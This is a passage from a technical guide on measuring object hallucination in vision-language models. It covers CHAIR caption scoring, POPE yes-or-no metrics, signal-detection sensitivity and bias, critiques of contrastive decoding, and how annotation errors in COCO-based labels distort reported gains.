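Lee found a real case close to this example. He examined four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B tuned with preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. One version, RLAIF-V, cut CHAIRi from 14.4% to 3.4%. Its captions were slightly longer than the baseline's, at 93 words compared with 90, but they named 2.2 different kinds of object instead of 3.2, and recall fell from 80.5% to 68.4%. F1 rose by 1.8 points, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 4.0. None of the four versions had an F1 gain whose confidence interval excluded zero.

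Lee then asked how much of the improvement the baseline could achieve just by stopping earlier. A language model ends its text by generating a special end token, and adding a positive constant to that token's score makes the model stop sooner. For each trained version, Lee raised the constant until the baseline's recall matched that version's on one half of the images, then compared the two models on the other half.

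With recall matched, early stopping reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's gain in CHAIRi, 77% of CHAIR-DPO's and 86% of CSR's. On a second set of 500 COCO images, the shares were 58%, 61% and 74%. When Lee matched word counts instead, early stopping reproduced none of RLAIF-V's gain, 14% of CHAIR-DPO's and 22% of CSR's, so a length-matched comparison would have attributed most or all of each gain to the training.

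At equal recall, RLAIF-V's CHAIRi was still 4.3 points below the baseline's (confidence interval 2.6 to 6.1). On AMBER, a benchmark with its own coverage score, early stopping reproduced only 20% of RLAIF-V's gain. So RLAIF-V probably hallucinates less at a given level of coverage, though by much less than the raw 11.0 points.

Lee lowered the end token's score to make models trained with RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write more, but this recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall because 94% to 96% of the added mentions repeated objects already in the caption. Repetition also distorts CHAIRi. For the baseline, 14.4% of all mentions were hallucinated, but 26.4% of distinct objects were, because the model repeats real objects more often than invented ones.

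### What each control leaves open

| Control | What it makes equal | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Common token limit | Maximum length | Captions that end before the limit |
| Truncation | Length of captions that reach the cut | Shorter captions, and all mentions after the cut |
| Matching on actual length | Word count | Objects per word, and which images remain |
| Regression on length | Estimated word count | Objects per word, and the shape of the curve |
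| Recall or F1 beside CHAIR | Nothing | How much of the fall comes from naming less |
| Matching on recall | Coverage of annotated objects | Objects outside the annotations |

With greedy decoding, limiting captions to 64 tokens is the same control as cutting them after the first 64, because both produce the same text. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) cuts them afterward. After truncation, the treated version of each of the four base models still had a lower CHAIRs, and F1 was no worse. This is useful evidence, but only about the openings of captions. A shared limit also does not guarantee equal lengths. Sandhu and colleagues found that their treated model still wrote shorter captions within each limit.

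Matching captions on length after generating them creates a selection problem. If the intervention shortens most captions, the pairs of equal length come from images where it changed the caption little, and those images may not be typical. Adjusting for length with regression keeps every image, but requires extrapolation if the baseline's captions are all longer than the intervention's.

Some papers instead divide the number of hallucinated mentions by caption length. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports hallucinated mentions per 100 generated tokens and takes a lower rate as evidence that shorter output doesn't explain the improvement. A lower rate isn't enough to establish this, because the rate also falls if the model leaves out later mentions, which are more likely to be hallucinated, or pads the caption with words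 that name no object.

Reporting recall takes little extra work and often shows whether a model hallucinates less or just writes shorter, more cautious captions. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) trained models to stop earlier. LLaVA's captions shrank from 58 words to 40 and its CHAIRs fell from 35.4% to 27.0%, but CHAIRi barely changed and recall dropped from 64.8% to 57.1%. MiniGPT-v2's captions shrank from 87 words to 62 and its CHAIRs fell by 11 points, while recall stayed at about 66%. MiniGPT-v2's result is clearly better, but readers couldn't tell from CHAIRs and word counts alone.

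Without recall, a reader often can't tell why CHAIRs fell. In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a comparison method called VTI had a CHAIRs of 36.0%, against a baseline of 53.0%, but its captions had 18% fewer words and its CHAIRi was no better. The paper attributes VTI's result partly to describing less. But with 8 mentions per caption and an error rate of 15%, the formula above shows that 18% fewer mentions would account for only about 7 of the 17 points. Object mentions may have fallen by more than 18%, or the errors may have been concentrated in fewer captions.

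*Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) found that nearly all the methods it compared reduced recall, so some loss is normal. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the use, which F1 doesn't account for because it weights precision and recall equally. A reader who cares most about correctness might reasonably prefer RLAIF-V to its baseline even if their F1 scores were identical.

A claim that an intervention improved the model's use of the image requires comparing it with the baseline at equal recall. This takes little compute with greedy decoding, because adding a larger constant to the end token's score only cuts the same caption off earlier. One baseline run that stores the token probabilities therefore gives the whole curve of hallucination against recall. Even a result below that curve isn't conclusive, since Lee found that prompting the baseline for a short answer also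 gave a result below it.

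## Scoring yes-or-no answers with POPE

Yes-or-no questions require the model to answer about a named object, so it can't improve its score by writing a shorter caption or leaving out doubtful objects. Caution still matters, because a model that answers "no" whenever it is unsure says "yes" to fewer absent objects than an equally perceptive model that answers "yes" when unsure.

### How POPE chooses its questions

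POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, uses 500 random images from COCO's validation set, each with at least three annotated objects. Li and colleagues wrote six questions per image in the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about annotated objects and three about absent ones. They picked the absent objects in three ways, which gives three sets of 3,000 questions:

- In the random set, they are any COCO classes missing from the image.
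- In the popular set, they are the most common classes in the dataset that the image lacks.
- In the adversarial set, they are the missing classes that most often occur together with the objects in the image. A photograph of a laptop and a keyboard may get a question about a mouse.

Li and colleagues based the popular and adversarial sets on their finding that roughly half of the hallucinated objects in captions belonged to COCO's ten most common classes. They also built versions from two other image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA.

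Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE* that the 1,500 "yes" questions are the same in all three sets. Only the absent objects differ, so an average over the sets counts the same "yes" questions three times. With greedy decoding, a model's results on these questions should also match across the sets. If they don't, the evaluators may have sampled the answers or used slightly different question files.

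Li and colleagues compared two models' yes-or-no answers with their captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 mentioned 5 of the 1,445 it had denied. These results don't establish that a model would mention the objects it answers "yes" about. It may answer "yes" about a bench that it would never have mentioned in a caption, so a false-yes rate doesn't estimate how often captions contain hallucinations.

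### Six scores from one table

These are the answers of InternVL2.5-26B, an open vision-language model, on the adversarial set with COCO's original labels, as Neuhaus and Hein tabulate them:

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 1,402 | 98 |
| Object absent | 361 | 1,139 |

All the usual scores come from these four numbers:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
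|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (1,402 + 1,139) / 3,000 | 84.7% |
| Precision | 1,402 / (1,402 + 361) | 79.5% |
| Recall | 1,402 / 1,500 | 93.5% |
| F1 | 2 × 1,402 / (2 × 1,402 + 361 + 98) | 85.9% |
| Yes-ratio | (1,402 + 361) / 3,000 | 58.8% |
| False-yes rate | 361 / 1,500 | 24.1% |

Recall here is the share of "yes" questions that the model answers correctly, not the object recall of a caption. Li and colleagues describe precision and recall as the shares of "yes" and "no" questions answered correctly, respectively, but their numbers follow the standard definitions above. A reader who took their description literally would interpret a recall of 93.5% as a false-yes rate of 6.5%, when the true rate is 24.1%.

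Of the six, only the false-yes rate is a hallucination rate. Li and colleagues chose F1 as their main metric, however, and most papers still lead with it. If $H$ is recall and $F$ the false-yes rate, then with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions

$$F_1=\frac{2H}{1+H+F}.$$

Without using the image, a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 66.7%, one that flips a coin gets 50%, and one that always answers "no" gets zero.

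This also weakens one of the original arguments for POPE, that its scores vary little with the wording of the question. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA the questions in four wordings, and the standard deviation of F1 was 0.8 points, compared with 3.2 points for CHAIRi over four caption prompts. But LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time with the standard wording, and its four F1 scores lay between 66.7% and 68.7%. A model that answers "yes" to nearly every question will get a stable F1 however the question is worded.

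### Two models with the same F1

Averaged over the three sets, two of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested have almost the same F1:

| | InternVL2.5-26B | Ovis2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Recall | 93.5% | 86.0% |
| Yes-ratio | 54.0% | 45.5% |
| False yeses per 1,500 | 217 | 76 |
| False-yes rate | 14.4% | 5.1% |

InternVL2.5-26B wrongly answers yes to almost three times as many questions about absent objects. It also correctly answers yes to 112 more questions about present objects, and the two differences cancel out in F1. Near these values, raising recall by one point increases F1 about as much as lowering the false-yes rate by 1.2 points.

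The order of the two models isn't reliable either, because it depends on how F1 is computed. The table averages the F1 scores of the three sets. Computing F1 once from the averaged counts puts Ovis2-8B first, with 90.0% against 89.9% for InternVL2.5-26B.

Some papers, such as *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), score POPE only by accuracy and F1. A reader can recover the missing rates from these two. If $A$ is accuracy,

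$$H=\frac{F_1(1-A)}{1-F_1},\qquad F=1+H-2A.$$

For scores around 88%, rounding to one decimal place can put the recovered false-yes rate off by about one percentage point. The recovered rate is still accurate enough to tell 5% from 14%.

### Ability and inclination

Ovis2-8B could give fewer false yeses because it is better at telling present objects from absent ones, or because it requires stronger evidence before answering "yes". Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes it, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. In POPE, the evidence for a bench is usually stronger when the photograph contains one, but some photographs without a bench also look as if they had one.

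Suppose the evidence follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for absent objects and on $d'$ for present ones, and the model answers "yes" above a threshold $t$. Let $z(p)$ be the point below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Then $z(F)=-t$ and $z(H)=d'-t$. Subtracting one from the other gives the sensitivity, and the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the two centres gives the bias:

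$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=t-\frac{d'}{2}=-\frac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)].$$

A negative $c$ is an inclination to say "yes" and a positive $c$ an inclination to say "no". For the two models:

| | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | Sensitivity $d'$ | Bias $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1.51 | −1.06 | 2.57 | −0.23 |
| Ovis2-8B | 1.08 | −1.64 | 2.72 | +0.28 |

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) equates a sensitivity of 2 with 84% accuracy and a sensitivity of 3 with 93%, for a model with no bias toward yes or no. The two models are therefore close in ability, with Ovis2-8B slightly ahead, and differ mainly in how readily they answer yes.

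If InternVL2.5-26B kept its sensitivity but had the bias of Ovis2-8B, its false-yes rate would fall from 14.4% to 5.9%, a relative reduction of 59% with no improvement in perception. But recall would drop to 84.3%, and F1 would fall slightly, from 89.9% to 88.7%.

The individual sets make the point more sharply:

| Set | Model | F1 | False-yes rate | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
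| Random | InternVL2.5-26B | 94.7% | 4.0% | 3.26 | +0.12 |
| Random | Ovis2-8B | 91.7% | 1.5% | 3.26 | +0.55 |
| Popular | InternVL2.5-26B | 89.6% | 15.3% | 2.54 | −0.24 |
| Popular | Ovis2-8B | 90.1% | 4.9% | 2.73 | +0.29 |
| Adversarial | InternVL2.5-26B | 85.9% | 24.1% | 2.22 | −0.40 |
| Adversarial | Ovis2-8B | 88.3% | 8.8% | 2.43 | +0.14 |

On the random set the two models have equal sensitivity, yet F1 ranks InternVL2.5-26B first among the 17 models and Ovis2-8B ninth. On the adversarial set they swap places. The table also shows that bias values are comparable only when they come from the same questions. InternVL2.5-26B's bias moves from +0.12 on the random set to −0.40 on the adversarial set, although its answers to the "yes" questions are identical. The harder absent objects produce stronger evidence for "yes", which moves the midpoint from which bias is measured, while the model's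 threshold for answering "yes" may not have moved.

The yes-ratio is a quicker check. Under this model, it is 50% if and only if the bias is zero. *HallusionBench* (2023), another test built on yes-or-no questions, adds the share of wrong answers that are false yeses. That share is 69% for InternVL2.5-26B and 27% for Ovis2-8B.

Not all of these models are biased towards "yes", though researchers often treat that bias as normal. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) reports that the bias turns up in many kinds of yes-or-no tasks and that its causes are poorly understood. In 2023, three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested on POPE answered "yes" more than 95% of the time. In the newer table, however, 12 of the 17 models said "yes" to fewer than half of the questions.

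Signal detection is an approximation. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested its central assumption on text-only language models by changing how inclined they were to give one answer. Sensitivity should have stayed the same, but it changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. A difference of 0.15 between two models, like the one above, is therefore weak evidence that one has better perception. The formulas also fail if a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because $z$ becomes infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* avoids this by calculating the rate as $(x+0.5)/(n+1)$ for $x$ "yes" answers out of $n$.

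### The dispute over contrastive decoding

VCD belongs to a family of methods called contrastive decoding, which run the model a second time in a way meant to provoke hallucination and subtract the resulting scores from the normal ones. For the second run, VCD adds noise to the image, ICD adds a misleading instruction, and SID keeps only the parts of the image that the model attends to least. Let $m$ be the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "no") for the normal run and $m'$ for the provoked one. The method answers according to

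$$m+\alpha(m-m'),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast and is usually 1.

Papers on these methods had reported good results on POPE. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argued in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that the gains were unrelated to hallucination. They gave one explanation for greedy decoding and another for sampling.

They found that under greedy decoding, the contrast mostly turns "no" into "yes". On COCO's random set, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39.2% of questions about the normal images and 28.2% about the noisy ones. The noise hid objects and didn't provoke hallucinations. Subtracting the scores from the noisy images, which lean towards "no", pushes the final answer towards "yes". This raises accuracy if the model was saying "yes" too rarely.

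To test this, Yin and colleagues built two methods that can't reduce hallucination. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. This forced-yes method beat VCD in all nine combinations of three models and three COCO sets. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are below, with recall and the false-yes rate calculated from the published accuracy and yes-ratio:

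| Set | Method | Accuracy | Yes-ratio | Recall | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Greedy baseline | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| Random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| Random | Forced yes | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% |
| Adversarial | Greedy baseline | 83.6% | 42.6% | 76.2% | 9.0% |
| Adversarial | VCD | 81.9% | 53.1% | 85.0% | 21.2% |
| Adversarial | Forced yes | 83.6% | 50.1% | 83.7% | 16.5% |

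On the random set, VCD raised accuracy by 1.5 points but more than tripled the rate of false "yes" answers, the object hallucinations it was meant to reduce. Sensitivity fell from 2.75 to 2.46. Forcing "yes" lowered it only to 2.67, and because that method just moves the threshold, this small fall probably comes from error in the normal approximation.

The same push toward "yes" lowers accuracy when the model already says "yes" often enough. On GQA's adversarial set, the baseline answered "yes" to 54% of the questions. VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%, and forcing "yes" lowered it to 76.4%.

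The explanation for sampling is a side rule called the adaptive plausibility constraint, which removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction, often a tenth, of the most probable token's. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked about a phone that wasn't there and gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%. Plain sampling would give the wrong answer about once in 11 tries. The constraint removes "yes" because 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, so sampling gives the same answer as greedy decoding.

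Yin and colleagues therefore applied the constraint without the contrast. On COCO's random set, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy was 83.6% with plain sampling, 85.4% with the constraint, 87.8% with VCD and 87.1% with greedy decoding. VCD's gain is 4.2 points over plain sampling but only 0.7 over greedy decoding. The constraint accounts for 1.8 of the 4.2 points, so the paper's claim that it accounts for nearly all of the gain is too strong here. The push towards "yes" probably explains much of the rest.

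These controls can't establish that two methods work in the same way, because different methods can produce equal scores. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), a separate group, tried to address this in a follow-up, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, by measuring how much the log-odds of "yes" changed on each question. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD added 3.32 to the log-odds where the model had wrongly said "yes", and 3.60 where it had rightly said "yes". It raised the log-odds of the wrong answer in 96.5% of the hallucinated cases.

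They then dropped the contrast and added one constant to the log-odds of "yes" on all 9,000 COCO questions. The best constant gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for both VCD and ICD, and 85.89% for SID. Replacing VCD's push on each question with the average push raised its accuracy from 85.04% to 86.48%, so the variation in VCD's pushes between questions made the answers worse.

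Bendre and colleagues chose the constant on the same questions they tested it on, but a single number fitted to 9,000 answers can't overfit by much. More seriously, they ran this analysis on only one model, an old one. They also compared the pushes only on questions where the model had already said "yes", whereas VCD mostly changes "no" answers. SID's push did carry some information about the image (3.11 for present objects and 1.61 for absent ones), although a constant still beat it. The case against VCD's gains on POPE is therefore strong, but the case against contrastive methods in general is weaker.

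Some later papers still use the comparison that Yin and colleagues criticised. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) samples its answers and uses "regular decoding" as the baseline. In *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*, Fieback, Balar and colleagues (2025) report F1 gains of up to 23.02 points, or 33%, using nucleus sampling, which draws from the most probable tokens. Those figures imply a baseline F1 of about 70%, barely above the 66.7% that always answering "yes" would score. Their method subtracts the output of a trained hallucination detector, so the criticism of VCD doesn't automatically apply, but a sampled baseline can't show whether it does. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) provides a much more informative comparison because it uses greedy decoding as a baseline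 and reports how far the yes-ratio is from balance.

### Applying the same control to an intervention

For any intervention on a model's internals, researchers can add a constant to the baseline's log-odds of "yes" so that its recall equals the treated model's, and then compare the two false-yes rates. This is the yes-or-no counterpart of matching captions on object recall, and it takes just as little compute.

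*CAST* (2026), which steers a model's attention, cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's false yeses on the popular set from 274 to 120, a relative reduction of 56%, while correct yeses fell from 1,360 to 1,277. Sensitivity rose from 2.23 to 2.45, and bias shifted toward "no", from −0.21 to +0.18. The false-yes rate fell from 18.3% to 8.0%. With the new bias and the old sensitivity, it would have fallen to 9.8%, so a greater tendency to answer "no" could account for more than four fifths of the reduction.

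*CAST* presents the result as a reduction in yes-bias, which fits these numbers. The rise in sensitivity may also be a real improvement. But forcing "yes" slightly lowered measured sensitivity in Yin and colleagues' experiment, so a push towards "no" might slightly raise it. Matching the baseline on recall would avoid this problem, because it doesn't assume normal distributions.

### Reading the answer from the output

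Extraction can go wrong with yes-or-no answers too. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined evaluation code that compares the model's scores for the tokens "yes" and "no" instead of reading the generated text. The vocabulary of LLaVA-1.5-7B has several tokens for each word, which differ in capitalisation and in whether they include a leading space. The code compared the lower-case tokens without a space, but across 9,000 questions the model always began its answer with a capitalised word after a space.

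On the adversarial set, this code counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes". This error raised the false-yes rate from 12.1% to 56.1% and lowered F1 from 82.2% to 76.1%, without any change in the model's answers.

Jayakumar and Thilak also collected the baseline F1 scores that six papers report for the same model and set, which range from 73.5% to 82.1%. Five of the six papers report a gain smaller than the 6.1 points that the faulty code can produce, and none describes how it read the answers. This doesn't show that any of them used such code, since differences in the prompt, decoding or numerical precision could also explain the range. Still, a gain is hard to interpret unless the same script scored both the baseline and the intervention.

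Reading the generated text is usually safer. But for InstructBLIP, searching the text for the first "yes" or "no" gave an F1 of 66.67% on all three sets, because the searched text didn't begin with the answer. Using LLaVA-1.5's token numbers to score two other models gave an F1 of zero. A model that always gives the same answer would get one of these two values, so either one is a reason to inspect the raw output. Li and colleagues add that a model sometimes replies without using "yes" or "no", and a study needs a rule for such replies.

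### Where models stand now

The table by Neuhaus and Hein covers open models up to early 2025, so it doesn't show how today's leading models rank. By then, models already had little room to improve on the random set. Eight of the 17 models gave fewer than 25 false yeses to 1,500 questions, and the lowest count was 10.

At such low rates, a fall from 10 false yeses to 5 is a 50% relative reduction and raises sensitivity by 0.24, more than *CAST*'s entire gain on the popular set. Wrong labels also matter more when so few errors remain, and Neuhaus and Hein found enough of them to change the F1 ranking.

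Saturation also changes what F1 rewards. On the random set, Ovis2-8B missed 210 present objects and wrongly said "yes" to only 22 absent ones. Misses outnumbered false "yes" answers for 16 of the 17 models. The easiest way to raise F1 on this set is therefore to say "yes" more often, even if hallucinations increase, as they did with VCD.

On the adversarial set, these models' false-yes rates still ranged from 4.3% to 33.7%. For stronger models, Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding a benchmark such as DASH-B, which has a similar design but harder questions about absent objects.

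## How wrong annotations change the scores

POPE's answer key comes from COCO's object outlines, so a model's correct "yes" about a chair that the annotators overlooked counts as a false positive. To find out how often this happens, Neuhaus and Hein relabelled POPE's 500 COCO images. Two people agreed on one of three labels for each question: "yes" if the object is visible, "no" if it isn't, and "ambiguous" if it's unclear. The new label set, RePOPE, corrects the wrong answers and drops the ambiguous questions.

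| POPE's answer | Set | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All three (same questions) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | Random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No | Popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No | Adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| No | Average | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels come from look-alikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels come from objects that are barely visible, such as people behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Wrong "no" labels are rarer in the random set because the questions in the other two sets are about objects that are likely to be in the picture. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions. COCO's annotators didn't agree on whether a teddy bear is a bear, or whether an airport vehicle is a car.

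### Why false yeses rose on one set and fell on another

With the new labels, the number of false positives on the random set nearly doubled for most of the 17 models. On the adversarial set, it fell slightly. The change in each set depends on how many false positives the corrections add and how many they remove.

The additions come from 139 questions whose answer changed from "yes" to "no". They are in all three sets, so they add the same number of false yeses to each. The removals come from "no" questions that turned out to be wrong or ambiguous. There are only 24 of these in the random set but 142 in the adversarial set. For InternVL2.5-26B, the published counts narrow the numbers to these ranges:

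| | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| False yeses with POPE's labels | 60 | 361 |
| Removed (object present or ambiguous) | 0 to 24 | 95 to 119 |
| Added (from the 139 questions) | 51 to 75 | 51 to 75 |
| False yeses with RePOPE's labels | 111 | 317 |

The model's false-yes rate rose from 4.0% to 6.9% on the random set and fell from 24.1% to 21.2% on the adversarial set, although its answers were the same.

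InternVL2.5-26B also fell from first place to tenth by mean F1. Its own F1 rose, but the scores of more cautious models, such as Ovis2-8B, rose much more:

| Average over the three sets | InternVL2.5-26B | Ovis2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects missed | 98 → 12 | 210 → 64 |
| False yeses | 217 → 215 | 76 → 77 |
| All errors | 315 → 227 | 286 → 141 |
| F1 | 90.1% → 91.3% | 90.0% → 94.1% |
| Rank | 1 → 10 | 2 → 3 |

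POPE's labels counted "yes" as the correct answer about the scooter, so a model that answered "no" was marked wrong. Correcting the labels halved Ovis2-8B's errors but removed only 28% of InternVL2.5-26B's. The top ten models had originally scored within 1.3 points of each other, so small changes in score could easily change their ranking.

RePOPE no longer has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions. Its random set has 1,159 "yes" questions and 1,615 "no" questions. A model that always answers "yes" would therefore get an F1 of 58.9% on that set instead of 66.7%, and a yes-ratio of 50% no longer indicates zero bias. Recall and the false-yes rate are still easy to interpret. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses RePOPE's labels for its COCO questions, so its scores on those questions aren't comparable with scores that use the original labels.

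### The effect on a reported reduction

Suppose a share $e$ of the "no" questions concerns objects that are in fact present. Let $f$ be the model's true false-yes rate and $t$ the rate at which it correctly answers "yes" about present objects. The observed false-yes rate is then

$$f_{\text{obs}}=(1-e)f+et.$$

The second term consists of correct answers that POPE counts as hallucinations. With $e$ = 2% and $t$ = 95%, it adds 1.9 percentage points. If an intervention halves the true rate from 4% to 2%, the observed rate falls from 5.8% to 3.9%, and the 50% reduction looks like 34%.

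The fall in percentage points is almost unaffected, at 1.96 instead of 2.0, because the same 1.9 points are in both rates and cancel out. The relative reduction is affected more because it divides that fall by the inflated baseline.

This assumes that the intervention leaves $t$ unchanged. If it only makes the model answer "no" more readily, $t$ falls too, and part of the observed reduction comes from losing correct "yes" answers. With $f$ fixed at 4%, a drop in $t$ from 95% to 85% lowers the observed rate from 5.8% to 5.6%.

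A value of 95% for $t$ is probably too high, since annotators tend to overlook objects that are also hard for a model to recognise. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked the 137 "yes" answers from PaliGemma that POPE's labels marked as wrong. The object was present in 35 cases (25.5%), and another 31 (22.6%) were ambiguous. RePOPE identifies 77 wrong "no" labels across POPE's three sets, which suggests that PaliGemma answered "yes" to about 45% of them (35 of 77), though this estimate is rough because it combines two rounds of labelling. With $t$ = 45%, the 50% reduction in the example would look like 41%.

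Correcting the labels can change the measured gap between two systems. In *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), a small model answers first, often after zooming in on part of the image, and passes uncertain questions to a larger model. Ding and Zhang compared this system with DeepEyes-7B, an agent that zooms in on its own, and graded the same answers with both label sets. On the random set, their system scored 93.1% and the agent 92.1% with the original labels. With RePOPE's corrected labels, their system scored 96.8% and the agent 93.1%. The lead grew from 1.0 to 3.7 points, and the reduction in errors relative to the agent grew from 13% to 54%.

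Ding and Zhang also looked at the questions that the small model answered with high confidence without zooming in on the image. By POPE's labels, 234 of these answers were wrong. RePOPE reversed the label for 137 of them and dropped 41 as ambiguous, which leaves 56 clear errors. Almost all of the 234 were "no" answers about objects that POPE lists as present. Because the three sets share their "yes" questions, most of these errors probably come from the same questions counted three times.

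Their system came first with either set of labels. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark for contrastive decoding, also found a stable ranking after deleting annotations from 200 images. In one version, most of the deleted annotations were of small objects. But the sizes of the differences can be unreliable even when the ranking is stable, as the change from 13% to 54% shows.

### DASH-B and harder absent objects

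Label errors matter less when models make more real errors. In the formula above, with $e$ = 2% and $t$ = 95%, a true fall from 50% to 25%, which is a 50% reduction, would appear as a 48% reduction. This is one advantage of DASH-B, the harder benchmark.

Augustin and colleagues built DASH-B by automatically searching a very large collection of web images. The search looks for images in which a model answers "yes" when asked whether an object is present, but a separate object detector doesn't detect it even at a very low threshold. PaliGemma, for example, answered "yes" for a leopard in pictures of beads. The researchers kept images that also produced the same error in two other models, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, and two people confirmed that the object was absent. This gave 1,341 images for 70 objects, and the researchers added the same number of images that do contain the objects.

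Three open models from early 2025 or before had an average false-yes rate of 4.0% on POPE and 51.4% on DASH-B. For Ovis2-8B, the rates were 5.1% and 55.2%. These results are too old to describe current models, but they show that a model with a low false-yes rate on POPE can still have much room for improvement. When Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on other images from the same search, its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0% on DASH-B but fell from 87.2% to 86.4% on POPE.

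The images in DASH-B were selected because they misled models, so a model's false-yes rate on them doesn't estimate how often it hallucinates on ordinary photographs. The selection also disadvantages the models used in the search relative to newer ones.

### Correct mentions that CHAIR counts as hallucinations

CHAIR has the same problem when a caption names an object that is in the image but missing from both the outlines and the human captions. If a set of captions has $M$ object mentions, of which $H$ are hallucinated and $U$ are correct but unannotated, the observed score is

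$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{H+U}{M}.$$

An intervention can lower this score by reducing $U$ alone. Suppose the baseline makes 1,000 mentions, of which 80 are hallucinated and 40 are correct but unannotated, so its CHAIRi is 12.0%. The intervention makes the model more reluctant to name small objects, and 30 of the 40 unannotated mentions disappear. CHAIRi falls to 90 / 970, or 9.3%, a relative reduction of 23%, although all 80 hallucinations remain. The true hallucination rate rises slightly, from 8.0% to 8.2%.

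Matching the two models on object recall doesn't reveal this loss, because recall counts only annotated objects.

The unannotated objects are mostly small, as in the example. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated COCO's 2017 validation images and three other detection datasets. Some workers marked every possible object of each class, others drew boxes around the objects, and at least 11 people then judged each object's class. Experts separately checked 500 or 600 images per dataset for objects that the original annotators missed.

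| Dataset | Objects before | Objects after | Change | Share missed originally (expert check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% |

Missing objects were by far the most common serious error in COCO, while wrong class labels were rare. The new annotation contains 16,219 objects that COCO lacks, equal to 44.1% of COCO's original object count. Only 2,685 of them (7.3% of the original count) were at least 40 pixels tall and had a class probability of at least 80%.

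The estimates for COCO are hard to reconcile, because 16,219 is almost a third of 51,487 but the experts found only 13.1% missing. Part of the gap probably arises because COCO can mark a group, such as a crowd, as a single region, while the new annotation splits it into individuals.

These figures count individual objects, but POPE and CHAIR use only whether a class is present in the image, so none of the figures can serve as $e$ in the formula for POPE. If COCO's annotators outlined five people and missed a sixth, "person" is still listed as present. RePOPE's 1.7% is the better estimate of $e$ for POPE. CHAIR needs its own audit because its human captions mention some of the objects the annotators missed.

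### How to audit scored errors

A study can check its own labels without re-annotating a whole dataset:

1. **Sample errors from both models.** Start with the items on which only one model has a scored error, because these determine the difference in percentage points. Then add errors that both models share, since they affect the baseline rate and so the relative reduction.

2. **Include answers scored as correct.** Some hallucinations are hidden among them because of wrong "yes" labels. An audit of only InternVL2.5-26B's 60 scored false yeses on the random set would have missed at least 51 others that POPE had counted as correct.

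3. **Hide the model's name, its answer and the automatic score.** Show the auditor the whole image and ask whether the object is there. Even naming a class can influence people. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed class, its probability rose by 16.8 percentage points for COCO's kitchen objects and by 4.5 for its animals.

4. **Get two independent judgments and record the type of error.** *CLOSE* (2026) sorts CHAIR's scored hallucinations into absent, present, category boundary, word-sense mismatch and unclear, and confirms a hallucination only if both judgments are "absent". A present object or a boundary case means that the annotation is at fault. A word-sense mismatch, such as counting the "vessel" in "vessel sink" as a boat, is a fault in the extraction program. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found so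 many cases of "orange" used as a colour that it excluded the word from all its analyses.

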